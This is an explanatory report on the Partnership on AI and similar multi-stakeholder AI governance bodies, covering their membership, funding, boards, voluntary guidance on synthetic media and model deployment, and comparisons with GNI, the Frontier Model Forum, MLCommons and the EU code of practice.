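# The Partnership on AI and other multi-stakeholder AI governance bodies

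## What a multi-stakeholder AI body is, and how the Partnership on AI is run

A multi-stakeholder AI body is an organisation in which companies, civil society groups and academics jointly develop rules or advice about artificial intelligence, with or without governments. Civil society here means non-profit groups outside government and business, such as human rights organisations, unions and consumer groups. These bodies mostly issue voluntary guidance, which they do not enforce and which carries no legal penalty. The main example is the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit in San Francisco that a group of large technology companies announced in September 2016.

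A multi-stakeholder body is easy to confuse with a trade association, which also brings rival companies together but answers to those companies and argues for their interests. US tax law reflects this difference. PAI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts. ProPublica's *Association For Competitive Technology*, a record of the tax filings of a US trade group that took in $15.5 million in 2024, lists donations to that group as not deductible.

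A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes specifications exact enough that an engineer can test a product against them. PAI has come close to doing this. According to *Progress Through Partnership*, PAI's timeline of its first ten years, conversations at a 2019 PAI members' meeting inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a separate organisation that wrote and publishes a technical standard for recording where a picture or video came from. A regulator gets its authority from a statute, so it can demand documents from a company that never agreed to deal with it, and fine that company if it refuses.

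Companies, civil society groups and academics join for different reasons. Companies get an early look at the norms that customers and regulators may later expect, and some say over their wording. Partnership on AI quotes Peter Van Dyck of the law firm A&O Shearman, who joined a PAI committee, as saying that the firm gains "a seat at the table where global AI norms are shaped", which helps it advise clients. Civil society groups can put their requests directly to the people who build the systems. In the same announcement, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compared AI with aviation and medicine and hoped that PAI could bring the relevant parties together to put safeguards in place. Academics gain wider reach. Responsible AI UK, a research programme, presented its membership as a way to build international collaboration on governance.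 Members gave these reasons publicly, so they tend to be the presentable ones. Statt's news report on the launch gave a less flattering motive in its headline, *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI*.

### Founding

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016. The encyclopedia article *Partnership on AI* lists Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind as interim co-chairs. Some accounts, including the Partnership's own timeline, count five founders rather than six because Google already owned DeepMind.

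Apple arrived in January 2017. It still counts as a founding member because it had been working with the group before it formally joined, as the news report *Apple joins partnership for ai* explains. Apple's director was Tom Gruber, who worked on its Siri assistant, and six people from outside the founding companies joined the board with him. Ravipati, in *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board*, named them:

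- Carol Rose, executive director of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts
- Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation, a grant-maker
- Jason Furman, an economist who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers
- Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley
- Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University
- Dario Amodei, a research scientist at OpenAI

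Amodei could take a non-profit seat because OpenAI was then a non-profit research company. He now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. None of the six came from a union or consumer group.

The full board first met on 3 February 2017. Later that year the member organisations gathered in Berlin and agreed on a set of core values.

### Becoming a Partner

PAI calls its member organisations Partners. Organisations may apply at any time of year, and the board must approve every application, according to PAI's *Transparency and Governance* page. For-profit Partners make a charitable contribution every year, while non-profits pay no dues. The page doesn't state the amount companies contribute or explain how PAI might remove a Partner. Partners can leave voluntarily, as the digital rights group Access Now did in 2020.

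PAI reported 126 Partners in 2024 and 140 in December 2025. Of those 140, 25 had headquarters in the European Union or the United Kingdom. By July 2026 the community had passed 150 organisations in more than 20 countries, according to PAI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). The 2025 list includes the Associated Press, the BBC, the Ford Foundation, UNICEF, JPMorganChase, the IKEA retailer Ingka Group and dozens of university centres. It also includes at least one government body, the Korea AI Safety Institute.

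Partnership on AI hopes to shape how companies build AI, so it matters which developers belong. Its published list of Partners for 2025 includes OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and IBM. The list does not include Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral or any Chinese company that trains large models. Anthropic does not seem to have joined since. In April 2026, Partnership on AI welcomed five Partners: the law firm DLA Piper, the research institute ELLIS Alicante, the engineering consortium MLCommons, the Open Library Foundation and the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the economic gains from AI. The eight Partners it announced in October 2026 work on mental health and well-being.

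### Money

Companies supplied 53% of PAI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47%. Dollar totals are available only from its tax returns, which lag behind. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, shows total revenue of $9,023,889 and expenses of $8,372,133. Contributions accounted for $8.4 million of the revenue, and most of the rest came from rent. PAI had 28 employees that year, and nearly two-thirds of its spending was on pay.

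The earlier returns, collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, show that PAI relied for years on its founders' first gifts. It took in $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018 combined and spent less than $4 million. It then ran a deficit in each of the next five years, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million at the end of 2018 to $6.6 million at the end of 2023. The surplus of about $650,000 in 2024 was its first since 2018.

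The 2024 return also gives a rough measure of how much PAI depends on large donors. A US charity of this type must add up the amounts that individual donors gave over five years beyond 2% of the charity's total support, leaving out governments and publicly supported charities. For PAI, the threshold is about $700,000 per donor. The amounts above it came to $15.0 million, or 45% of the $33.3 million in contributions between 2020 and 2024. The true share from large donors is higher, since the sum leaves out the first $700,000 from each. The calculation does not separate companies from foundations.

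PAI's main protection against a donor buying a result is a rule on earmarking, or attaching a gift to a particular use. Under the governance rules, "primary corporate funding" counts as general operating support, so a company cannot direct its money to one study or receive a service in return. Partnership on AI's *Funding Disclosure*, a note attached to one of its studies, names Apple as a founding Partner and donor and explains that such money comes without a designated purpose.

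The word "primary" allows for other funding, and PAI does receive money for stated purposes alongside the general contributions, some of it through an arrangement with a company. According to the list of announcements on Partnership on AI's *Workstream* page, PAI and Microsoft launched a fund in December 2024 to support a new AI expert group. In July 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced a public tracker of responsible AI work and said that extra support from partners, which it did not name, was helping to pay for it. The earmarking rule also governs only what a gift is for, so a company can still stop giving.

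Partnership on AI (2026) announced its newest philanthropic grant, $500,000 from Humanity AI, on 12 May 2026. The grant equals about 5.5% of PAI's 2024 revenue. Humanity AI is a five-year, $500 million initiative that ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard, launched in October 2025. Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla are also PAI Partners.

### The board

PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profit organisations. The board started with six of each, with Google and DeepMind sharing a seat that rotates between them every year, and has since grown. A roster from before August 2025, on Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page, lists directors from Apple, Amazon, DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Intel and the bank Capital One. It also lists people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation, the University of Pretoria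 and the University of Washington's law school.

Directors oversee PAI's finances and approve its overall strategy and research framework, but they do not decide the content of projects. PAI says this is meant to keep directors from dictating findings, including findings that run against the founding companies' profits. The arrangement is also plausible on practical grounds, since the 2024 tax return lists directors as working roughly an hour a week each and full-time staff forty. Approving the framework still gives the board a say in which subjects PAI takes up, even if it has none in what a report on them concludes. A conflict-of-interest policy requires directors and key employees to disclose any financial interest in a transaction before the board.

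Company seats seem to stay with the company when a person leaves. The Partnership on AI announced that in August 2025 Francesca Rossi of IBM and Ben Coppin of DeepMind finished their terms, and Roslyn Docktor of IBM and Helen King of Google DeepMind joined. William Covington of the University of Washington left at the same time, and Christina Colclough, founder of The Why Not Lab, joined.

In March 2026, the Partnership on AI named Jatin Aythora, director of research and development at the BBC, as chair in place of Jerremy Holland of Apple. The new vice-chairs are Premkumar Natarajan of Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab. Every tax return from 2017 to 2023 lists Horvitz, of Microsoft, as chair, and Holland followed him, so Aythora is the first chair from outside the founding companies.

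### Working groups and committees

Below the board, PAI brings outside people into working groups and steering committees. Working groups each take on a subject. PAI started the first four in 2018 to set priority topics for research on fairness, transparency and accountability; AI in settings where failure endangers people; labour and the economy; and wider social effects. Steering committees give ongoing advice on a programme's direction. PAI formed one on AI and the media in 2019, and another on public policy after the first PAI Policy Forum in 2023.

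The European Steering Committee, whose first members PAI announced in December 2025, is the clearest example of what such a group does. It advises on strategy, programmes and partnerships in Europe, and its agenda includes how companies carry out the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, how AI might be audited, and chatbots that people treat as companions. Its 18 founding members include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Mastercard, as well as people from Chatham House, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Committee members need not come from Partner organisations. The Centre for European Policy Studies and the American University of Paris each have someone on the committee, though neither is on the 2025 list of Partners.

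PAI added two more groups in 2025. The Enterprise AI Steering Committee deals with organisations that use AI in their own business, and PAI also launched an initiative that year to guide such organisations in adopting AI. Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethics officer, speaks for the committee's work in Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*. On 29 October 2025, PAI launched the SAIGE Council, a standing panel of researchers and other experts from several disciplines. PAI wants the council to keep its work independent and rigorous and to watch for trends that staff might miss. PAI's chair is now a broadcaster's research director and its vice-chair is a bank executive, which gives organisations that buy AI much more prominence than in 2016, when nearly all the founders were companies that build it.

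### What PAI cannot do

PAI cannot enter a company, demand records or test a model that its developer wants to keep private. It does not license or certify products, and it cannot fine or otherwise punish anyone. Its best-known guidance, on AI-generated media and on releasing large models, is voluntary.

PAI's lack of inspection powers limits even its research on companies. In 2026 it assessed how well 13 model providers document the effects of their foundation models, which are AI models that are trained on broad data and that others can build applications on. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes how Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for the assessment. This method cannot establish what a provider knows but has not made public.

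The Global AI Progress Hub, a tracker that PAI announced in July 2026, has a similar limit, because PAI cannot compel companies to contribute to it. Organisations will record their own actions, progress and results in the hub, which will open to the public in spring 2027. An annual report will then assess whether those actions produce results, and a working group of PAI members and outsiders will guide the method. PAI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said at the launch that the field has plenty of principles but lacks proof, by which she meant a verified baseline of good practice that PAI will now have to build.

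## What the Partnership's guidance asks of companies

PAI has published two main sets of guidance for companies, one on realistic AI-made images, audio and video (February 2023) and one on the release of foundation models (October 2023). Both are voluntary, so their effect depends largely on how precisely PAI words its requests and whether anyone checks what companies do.

### The synthetic media framework

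The Partnership's 2023 guidance, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, contains 20 recommended practices for organisations that make or spread synthetic media. Synthetic media means images, audio or video generated or modified, usually with AI, that can often pass as genuine. The guidance does not cover text.

PAI spent a year drafting the framework with more than 50 organisations, including start-ups, social media platforms, news organisations and human rights groups. A steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks. On the framework's website, PAI calls itself "the primary arbiter of the Framework's language", so it decided the wording with advice from the participants. It deliberately limited policymakers' role, and it compares the framework to a constitution rather than a set of laws.

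The practices differ by role. Builders make the tools, creators use them to make media, and distributors publish or carry the results. PAI further divides distributors because a broadcaster chooses what it airs, while a social media platform mostly carries what its users post. One organisation can have several roles.

Much of the framework concerns disclosure, which can be direct or indirect. Direct disclosure reaches the audience, for example through a label or a spoken disclaimer. Indirect disclosure is embedded in the file, where software can read it. It might be a hidden watermark or a signed record of the file's origin that follows the standard set by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

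Under the guidance, only distributors that choose what they publish have an explicit duty to ensure that the people depicted have consented. These distributors need consent for distribution even if the person has already agreed to the making of the media. Creators should be open about how they got informed consent from the people they depict, except in reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive work.

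Suppose a broadcaster wants a news video in which a cloned voice reads out a letter by a former minister. Under the Partnership's guidance, the start-up that built the cloning tool should explain the tool's limits and risks, publish rules for its use and try to enforce them. It should also give the broadcaster a way to label the audio and do its best to embed a hidden signal in it.

As the creator, the production team should be able to explain how the minister agreed to the cloning. It should also disclose the clone, because viewers would otherwise think they were hearing the minister speak. When the broadcaster airs the video, it also becomes a distributor. It then needs the minister's consent to the broadcast and a label clear enough that no reasonable viewer could mistake the voice for a recording of the minister.

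If a viewer cuts off the label and posts the clip on a social network, the platform should disclose that the voice is synthetic once it confidently detects this. If the clip is harmful, the platform should promptly label it, show it to fewer people or remove it.

This last step is the weakest in the chain. The platform has to recognise the voice as synthetic, which is much harder if the start-up's hidden signal did not survive editing. PAI acknowledges that durable disclosure is an unsolved research problem. The guidance also uses soft wording throughout ("take steps", "make best efforts", "aim to"), so it would be difficult to show that a company had broken its commitments.

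### What the supporters submitted

Organisations that formally support the framework agreed to contribute a case example every year and to join a group that discusses how to apply it. PAI said from the start that it would not audit or certify them.

Of the 18 supporters, 11 are technology companies, two are broadcasters (the BBC and Canada's CBC) and five are civil society or research groups, by a count of the published case studies. Ten supporters delivered studies in March 2024, when PAI also added one of its own. Five more followed in November 2024 with studies of direct disclosure, and PAI had the last three by June 2025. PAI lists only one study from each supporter so far, despite the yearly promise. PAI's *10 things you should know about disclosing AI content*, however, describes the commitment as a single in-depth study.

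In Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024), OpenAI compares three ways to identify images made by its DALL·E 3 model. Metadata, descriptive information stored with the image, is cheap and in principle open to anyone, but a screenshot removes it. OpenAI thought motivated people could get round watermarks fairly easily too. It chose to build a classifier, a model that predicts whether DALL·E 3 made a given image. In early internal tests, the classifier was more than 99% accurate on unaltered images and more than 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping and compression.

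OpenAI decides who may use the classifier, so it doesn't help an ordinary person who comes across a DALL·E image. OpenAI acknowledged this drawback and criticized the framework, saying it found no guidance on whether builders should put accuracy and durability ahead of openness, or on who should have access to detection tools.

OpenAI later adopted metadata as well. According to its *Advancing content provenance*, it began adding C2PA records to DALL·E 3 images in 2024 and joined C2PA's steering committee. PAI deserves little of the credit, because OpenAI had already promised the White House in July 2023 that it would develop provenance or watermarking tools, and its case study lists keeping up with other companies' commitments among its goals.

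The CBC's study is about a decision not to use AI. Its reporters interviewed a teacher who had lost tens of thousands of dollars to an online romance fraud and would speak only if they hid his identity. The producers found software that would replace him with a virtual person while keeping his tone and emotions, which blurring tends to lose. The CBC's standards office refused to allow it, according to Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI to conceal a news source's identity* (2024). The office did not know how the company handled private footage, and it worried that the invented face might resemble a real person. It was also reluctant to create fake identities, since viewers would form impressions of a personality that did not exist, even with a label on screen.

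The CBC refused mainly because of its own journalistic standards, which it described as "more constraining than the Framework". The BBC, also a supporter, did swap interviewees' faces in a documentary. Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* credits the framework with helping the BBC to tell its audience clearly what it had done. Two public broadcasters with similar problems could both follow the framework and reach opposite answers. That fits PAI's comparison of the framework to a constitution, but it also means a producer cannot learn from the framework whether to use a synthetic face.

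Respeecher, a voice-cloning company, faced the same gap. According to the case summaries in Partnership on AI's *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery*, Respeecher's greatest obstacle was telling audiences that a voice was synthetic without spoiling the effect of a creative work. The framework explained how to disclose but not how to strike that balance.

In June 2025, PAI drew lessons from all 18 studies. Leibowicz and Cardona (2025), in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, grouped their recommendations under seven themes:

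- hire staff and do research so that policies keep up with the technology
- give audiences context about how media was made, beyond a simple "AI" label
- teach people how to interpret synthetic media and labels
- give priority to high-risk content, such as election material and child sexual abuse material
- write, follow and publish a synthetic media policy
- attach information about origin to all media, including authentic material
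- seek consent as a way to prevent harm, even when the data is already public

Some of these recommendations go further than the 2023 text. Leibowicz and Cardona advise creators to consult relatives or advocacy groups before depicting people who have died, and they want policymakers to consider regulating synthetic media in elections. They do not settle OpenAI's question about who should have access to a detection tool. They note that the themes rest on a limited sample. The organisations in it also chose to take part and wrote about themselves.

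PAI also planned to review the framework every year. It may have done so, but the 20 practices on its website still match the February 2023 text almost word for word.

### The model deployment guidance

The second set of guidance is for model providers, the organisations that train foundation models and make them available. PAI released *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* on 24 October 2023, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit, and invited public comments until January 2024.

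A provider visits PAI's website, chooses one of three model types and one of four release types, and receives a list of practices for that combination. The model types are:

- specialised models with a narrow purpose, such as music generators
- advanced models, which include voice cloning tools and general chatbots
- frontier models, which go significantly beyond the current state of the art

The release types are:

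- open access, where anyone can obtain the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work
- restricted access, where people use the model only through a service that the provider controls
- closed development, where only staff and a few outside testers can use it
- research release, where the provider shares limited work to demonstrate an idea

What counts as a "frontier" model changes over time. PAI's examples put GPT-4, one of the strongest models of 2023, in the middle category. According to PAI's website, a single feature, such as the ability to run commands or act directly in the world, can also place a model in the frontier category. Providers classify their own models, and PAI tells them to choose the more capable type if a model fits more than one.

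The full list has 22 guidelines.

| Stage | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Research and development (5) | Scan for new risks; develop and release in small steps; test security; publish a plan before development; set up risk management |
| Before release (6) | Test safety internally; give outside evaluators access; commission attacks on the model and share the findings; publish its "key ingredients"; write documentation for developers; restrict unsafe uses |
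| After release (4) | Monitor use; report incidents; plan for retiring the model; develop standards for transparency reports |
| Effects on society (7) | Support outside inspection; treat data workers fairly; check human rights effects; collect feedback; measure environmental effects; disclose synthetic content; assess severe risks to jobs |

PAI divides the practices under these guidelines into baseline practices, which it suggests as a minimum, and recommended practices, which go further.

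A provider that plans to offer a frontier model through its own restricted service receives all 22 guidelines. As a baseline practice, it should write a "pre-systems card" before research begins, setting out its plans for training data, testing and safety. Beyond the baseline, the guidance recommends that the provider prepare a written argument that the model is safe enough to develop and show the card to independent experts. The provider should then start at a smaller scale, test for risks as it goes and try the model in limited settings before a full launch.

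Before releasing a model, a company should give outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to evaluate it properly. The company should also publish details such as the computing power it used and its approach to training data, unless publishing them would be dangerous. PAI asks each company to write its own rules on when a model is too risky to release, and does not supply any.

The distinction between baseline and recommended practices affects what the public can learn. The 2024 checklist for restricted frontier models in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists taking part in efforts to agree on a standard for transparency reports as a baseline practice. Publishing regular reports on usage and violations is only a recommended practice, so a company could meet the baseline without publishing any.

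PAI's guidance has no list of practices for a provider that wants to release the weights of a frontier model. PAI advises the provider to start with a staged or restricted release and to consider openness only after showing that its safeguards work. This caution is justified because, as PAI notes elsewhere in the guidance, a developer that has released a model's weights in effect can't shut down the systems that other people build with them.

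PAI's guidance generally becomes more extensive as models become more capable and more widely available, but the most capable and most available models get the shortest advice. A company that publishes such a model's weights against PAI's advice has no checklist from PAI to follow.

### Who wrote it

The work began in PAI's safety steering committee in 2022 and formally started with a workshop that PAI and IBM hosted in April 2023. PAI consulted more than 40 institutions. It also named a working group of 15 people:

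| Background | Members | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 8 | Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Outside non-profits and universities | 5 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Alan Turing Institute, Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Centre for the Governance of AI, The Future Society |
| PAI staff | 2 | Partnership on AI |

Company staff in the group outnumbered outside non-profit and university staff by eight to five, whereas PAI's board is evenly split. Nobody in the group came from a union or consumer organisation, although the guidance covers data workers' pay and risks to jobs. Company staff know best which practices are feasible, and PAI stresses that the text does not represent the views of individual contributors or their employers. The group's membership alone doesn't show whether the companies weakened the guidance.

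The endorsements on the website are weaker evidence of support than they look, because all ten come from people who sat on PAI's board or one of its groups, or who had previously chaired the board. One of them, Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union, called the guidance a critical contribution but said updated regulation was also urgently needed.

### What happened to the promised updates

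PAI promised an updated version in 2024 and largely delivered it. Many of the public comments concerned open models and who is responsible once other companies modify a model. PAI and GitHub, a platform where developers share code, held a workshop on this, which led in July 2024 to Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024). The "value chain" is the series of organisations between a model's training and its final use. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) describes the report as guidance for those who build, host, adapt and serve AI that relies on openly available models.

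In November 2024, PAI published three checklists, for restricted frontier models, closed frontier models and open general-purpose models. The checklist for open models, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), divides duties among several kinds of organisation, including those that fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes). PAI still had no checklist for open frontier models.

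PAI also promised a group that would apply the guidance through "yearly case examples or analysis". No case examples from model providers seem to have appeared. PAI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which lists all its work in this area, has six entries. The latest is from November 2024, and none is a provider's account of how it used the guidance. The newer case studies in PAI's *Resource Library* are about workers and unions.

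PAI has turned some of its attention to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. In 2025 it published work on detecting agents' failures as they happen and on how existing laws and policies apply to agents. In October 2026 it published another paper, on gaps in what people can observe about agents.

### Do providers follow such practices?

PAI's staff began to assess companies instead of waiting for them to describe themselves. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya, 2025) examines how well 12 providers documented the effects of their models after release. It covers only part of the guidance and leaves out matters such as safety testing before launch.

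PAI and a working group from 18 organisations chose four practices: sharing information on usage, supporting research into effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. PAI broke these into 18 processes and rated 17, leaving out one in which providers are not the key actors. Pratt and Tanjaya searched public information for evidence of each process as of November 2024, then asked the providers to correct or add to the findings. Inflection, Mistral, Stability AI and OpenAI (a PAI Partner) did not respond.

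| Adoption | Providers (of 12) | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders; tracking watermarks or identifiers; systematic reporting of incidents to a third party |
| Low | 1–3, or partial only | Usage statistics; information on applications; reports on labour, on the environment and on synthetic content; summaries of incidents and violations; explaining what happens after feedback; incentives to give feedback |
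| Medium | 4–6 | Access for outside researchers; monitoring for incidents; monitoring for policy violations; summaries of feedback |
| High | 7–12 | Having a way to give feedback; committing resources to research on effects on society |

Eleven of the 17 processes had low adoption or none. Providers watched for abuse of their models but rarely told the public what they found. Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where companies had a business reason to act, such as using feedback from users to train better models. Although the Partnership relies on voluntary guidance, they concluded that policymakers may need to make rules where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest.

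The ratings may even make the companies look better than they are, because they record whether a process exists, not how well it works. A provider with a poor system for spotting abuse gets the same rating as one with a good system. On the other hand, some processes are much harder for open models. OpenAI can see how customers use a model on its own servers, whereas Meta can see little of what people do with a model they have downloaded. The study also can't show whether any company adopted a process because PAI had recommended it.

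PAI repeated the exercise in April 2026 with 13 providers. It dropped BigCode and Inflection and added Amazon and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) rates progress by the leading providers separately from progress by the rest. The leaders made significant progress on sharing usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. The rest made limited progress on reporting incidents. The public now has more information on how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still can't find out how common serious incidents and most kinds of misuse are.

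Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from a university institute, however, found that the transparency of foundation models declined in 2025 after improving the year before. Both findings can be true, since PAI looked only at information about effects after release. A few companies may be publishing more about how people use their models while the field as a whole becomes less open.

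## How similar bodies differ in membership, money and enforcement

PAI's staff had to judge model providers mostly from public documents. Five other arrangements show what a body gains or loses by choosing differently. The Global Network Initiative sends assessors into its member companies. The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies, and the engineering consortium MLCommons publishes tests. The European Union convened companies and civil society to write a code of practice linked to a law. In California, a 2025 bill, SB 813, would have let private organisations certify AI models, but the version that became law in 2026 is very different.

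| Arrangement | Who has a seat | Who pays | What it produces | What happens to a company that ignores the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Companies, non-profits and academics | Companies and foundations | Voluntary guidance, research | No penalty |
| Global Network Initiative | Companies, non-profits, investors and academics | Mainly company dues and grants | Principles, assessments of companies | Corrective steps, special review or expulsion |
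| Frontier Model Forum | Companies | Member companies | Technical reports, shared information on threats | No public penalty |
| MLCommons | Mostly companies and universities | Mainly member companies | Benchmarks | A poor grade, if MLCommons publishes one |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts as drafters, with about 1,000 participants | The EU | A way to show compliance with the AI Act | Closer scrutiny, and fines for breaking the Act |
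| SB 813 as proposed in 2025 | Private organisations chosen by the state's Attorney General | Developers, through certification fees | Safety certificates | Loss of the certificate and its legal protection |
| SB 813 as enacted in 2026 | A state agency, advised by outside groups | The state, with developers paying for any audits | Criteria for approving auditors | No penalty |

### The Global Network Initiative

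Twenty-two members founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 to help technology companies respond to government demands to hand over users' data or remove content. It had 106 members by the end of 2024, according to the *GNI Annual Report 2024*.

The Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter* gives companies up to six board seats, non-profits three, academics two and investors one, with an independent chair. It also requires nominal dues from members that are not companies. Companies pay on a sliding scale tied to their revenue.

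A company that joins GNI agrees to follow its principles on free expression and privacy, to assess itself after the first year, and to let an independent assessor check its compliance every two to three years after that.

The company picks the assessor from a list accredited by GNI's board, then negotiates and pays the fee. This gives assessors a reason to keep the client happy, as a similar arrangement does for financial auditors. GNI tries to limit this risk with rules on gifts and conflicts of interest. For 12 months after an assessment, the people who did it cannot take a job with the company or advise it on GNI matters.

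A GNI assessment has two parts. In the process review, the assessor checks whether a company has procedures for situations such as challenging a police order to hand over a journalist's call records. In the case studies, the assessor looks at what staff did when particular orders arrived. Aung (2024) explains in *Adapting GNI's Assessment Process to Meet Evolving Expectations* that GNI's members from outside industry nominate cases, so a company can't offer only the ones that flatter it. Assessors also interview staff and read internal documents, which PAI's researchers could not do.

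The company can correct factual errors and suggest redactions before the assessor's report goes to GNI. A small group of members then makes an initial decision. Until recently only the board took part in this step, but GNI has opened it to any member who accepts its training and confidentiality rules (Aung, 2025, *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*). The board still makes the final decision.

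The Global Network Initiative's board asks whether a company is making good-faith efforts to carry out the principles and is improving over time. The initiative's *Assessment FAQ* acknowledges that the board cannot determine whether a large company acted properly on each of the thousands of government requests it receives, so a company can pass this lenient test after mishandling some of them. All five companies in the 2015/16 round passed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments*. In a later round, the board assessed 11 companies and made five recommendations to four of them.

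A company that fails may have to take corrective steps or undergo special review, and the board can eventually expel it. Special review and expulsion each need votes from two-thirds of the full board and at least half of the directors from each group. Four of the six company directors, or the single investor, could therefore block either step.

The public learns little about individual companies because GNI combines the cases in its public reports and makes most of them anonymous, partly so that companies will share sensitive material. Each company must announce the outcome of its assessment within six months of GNI's report. Users who complain to GNI about a member get little help because, under its charter, GNI forwards complaints to the company until GNI sets up its own procedure.

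Two members left over the limits of GNI's audit system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had spent two years helping to write GNI's principles, resigned in 2013 after revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The government had ordered member companies not to discuss some of what it made them do, and EFF concluded that even an independent auditor could not uncover this interference. GNI could do little about it, since only governments could lift the orders.

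The business and human rights centre at New York University's Stern School left GNI in 2016 over problems that GNI could have addressed. Labowitz and Posner (2016), in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, wrote that GNI lacked staff, money and a shared vision, and still needed a credible and transparent way to evaluate companies. They also thought it was too early to agree on terms for admitting a group of telecom companies. GNI had revised its charter and accountability rules a year earlier, after a strategic review, but the centre's directors saw too little willingness to make deeper changes.

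The later reforms answer part of this criticism. More members now see the assessors' reports, but the public still does not.

GNI's current round of assessments covers 15 companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. For the first time, GNI is guiding assessors to look at how companies check the risks of their AI features. It planned to publish the results in its annual reports, and it released the 2025 report on 4 November 2026 (Anjum, 2026, *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*).

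### An all-company forum and a testing consortium

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work together on the safety of the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that develop such models can be members, and they fund the organisation. The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge. In 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about weaknesses in their models and threats to them.

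Leaving civil society out of the Forum may make companies more willing to describe an unfixed security flaw, because they would be telling a few rivals with the same problem rather than a group that includes campaigners and academics. But nobody in the Forum represents the people whom the models might harm, and outsiders can't tell whether members act on what they learn. Anthropic helped to found the Forum but is not a PAI Partner, so a leading developer can cooperate on safety without joining a body that gives non-profits half the board seats.

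MLCommons includes universities as well as companies. It began with benchmarks, or standard tests, that compare how fast computers run AI systems, and later moved into safety. According to the Partnership on AI, MLCommons now measures the accuracy, safety, speed and efficiency of AI.

MLCommons released its safety benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024. It tests a chatbot with thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, privacy and hate. Other AI models check whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. MLCommons then gives the chatbot one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent", based largely on how often its answers break the rules compared with those of reference models. MLCommons keeps some prompts secret so that developers can't train a model to pass.

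An AILuminate grade is easier to check than whether a company has followed PAI's advice. PAI asks a provider to "test safety internally", and two companies could both claim to have done so after very different amounts of work. With AILuminate, both companies' models would answer the same prompts, and a customer could compare the results. However, the benchmark covers much less than PAI's guidance. It does not measure how a developer treats data workers or whether it reports incidents. A model with a good grade for refusing harmful requests might also behave unsafely as an agent with access to a company's computers.

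MLCommons cannot stop a developer from selling a model that scores badly, so a low grade matters only if customers, insurers or regulators take it into account.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for what PAI calls foundation models. These duties are broad, so the Act provides for a code of practice that explains how providers can meet them. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, which began in the autumn of 2024.

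The EU process had about 1,000 participants, including model providers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups and academics. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, from the Partnership on AI (PAI), compares this approach to PAI's own. However, PAI's staff controlled the wording of its text, and companies provide about half of PAI's revenue, whereas the chairs who wrote the EU text worked for a public authority.

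Two civil society groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, still complained in April 2025 that model providers had been invited to separate workshops with the chairs while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak. The AI Office had a reason to consult providers separately, since they would have to carry out the measures and knew the most about their own systems. But the workshops also gave providers a private chance to argue for weaker rules.

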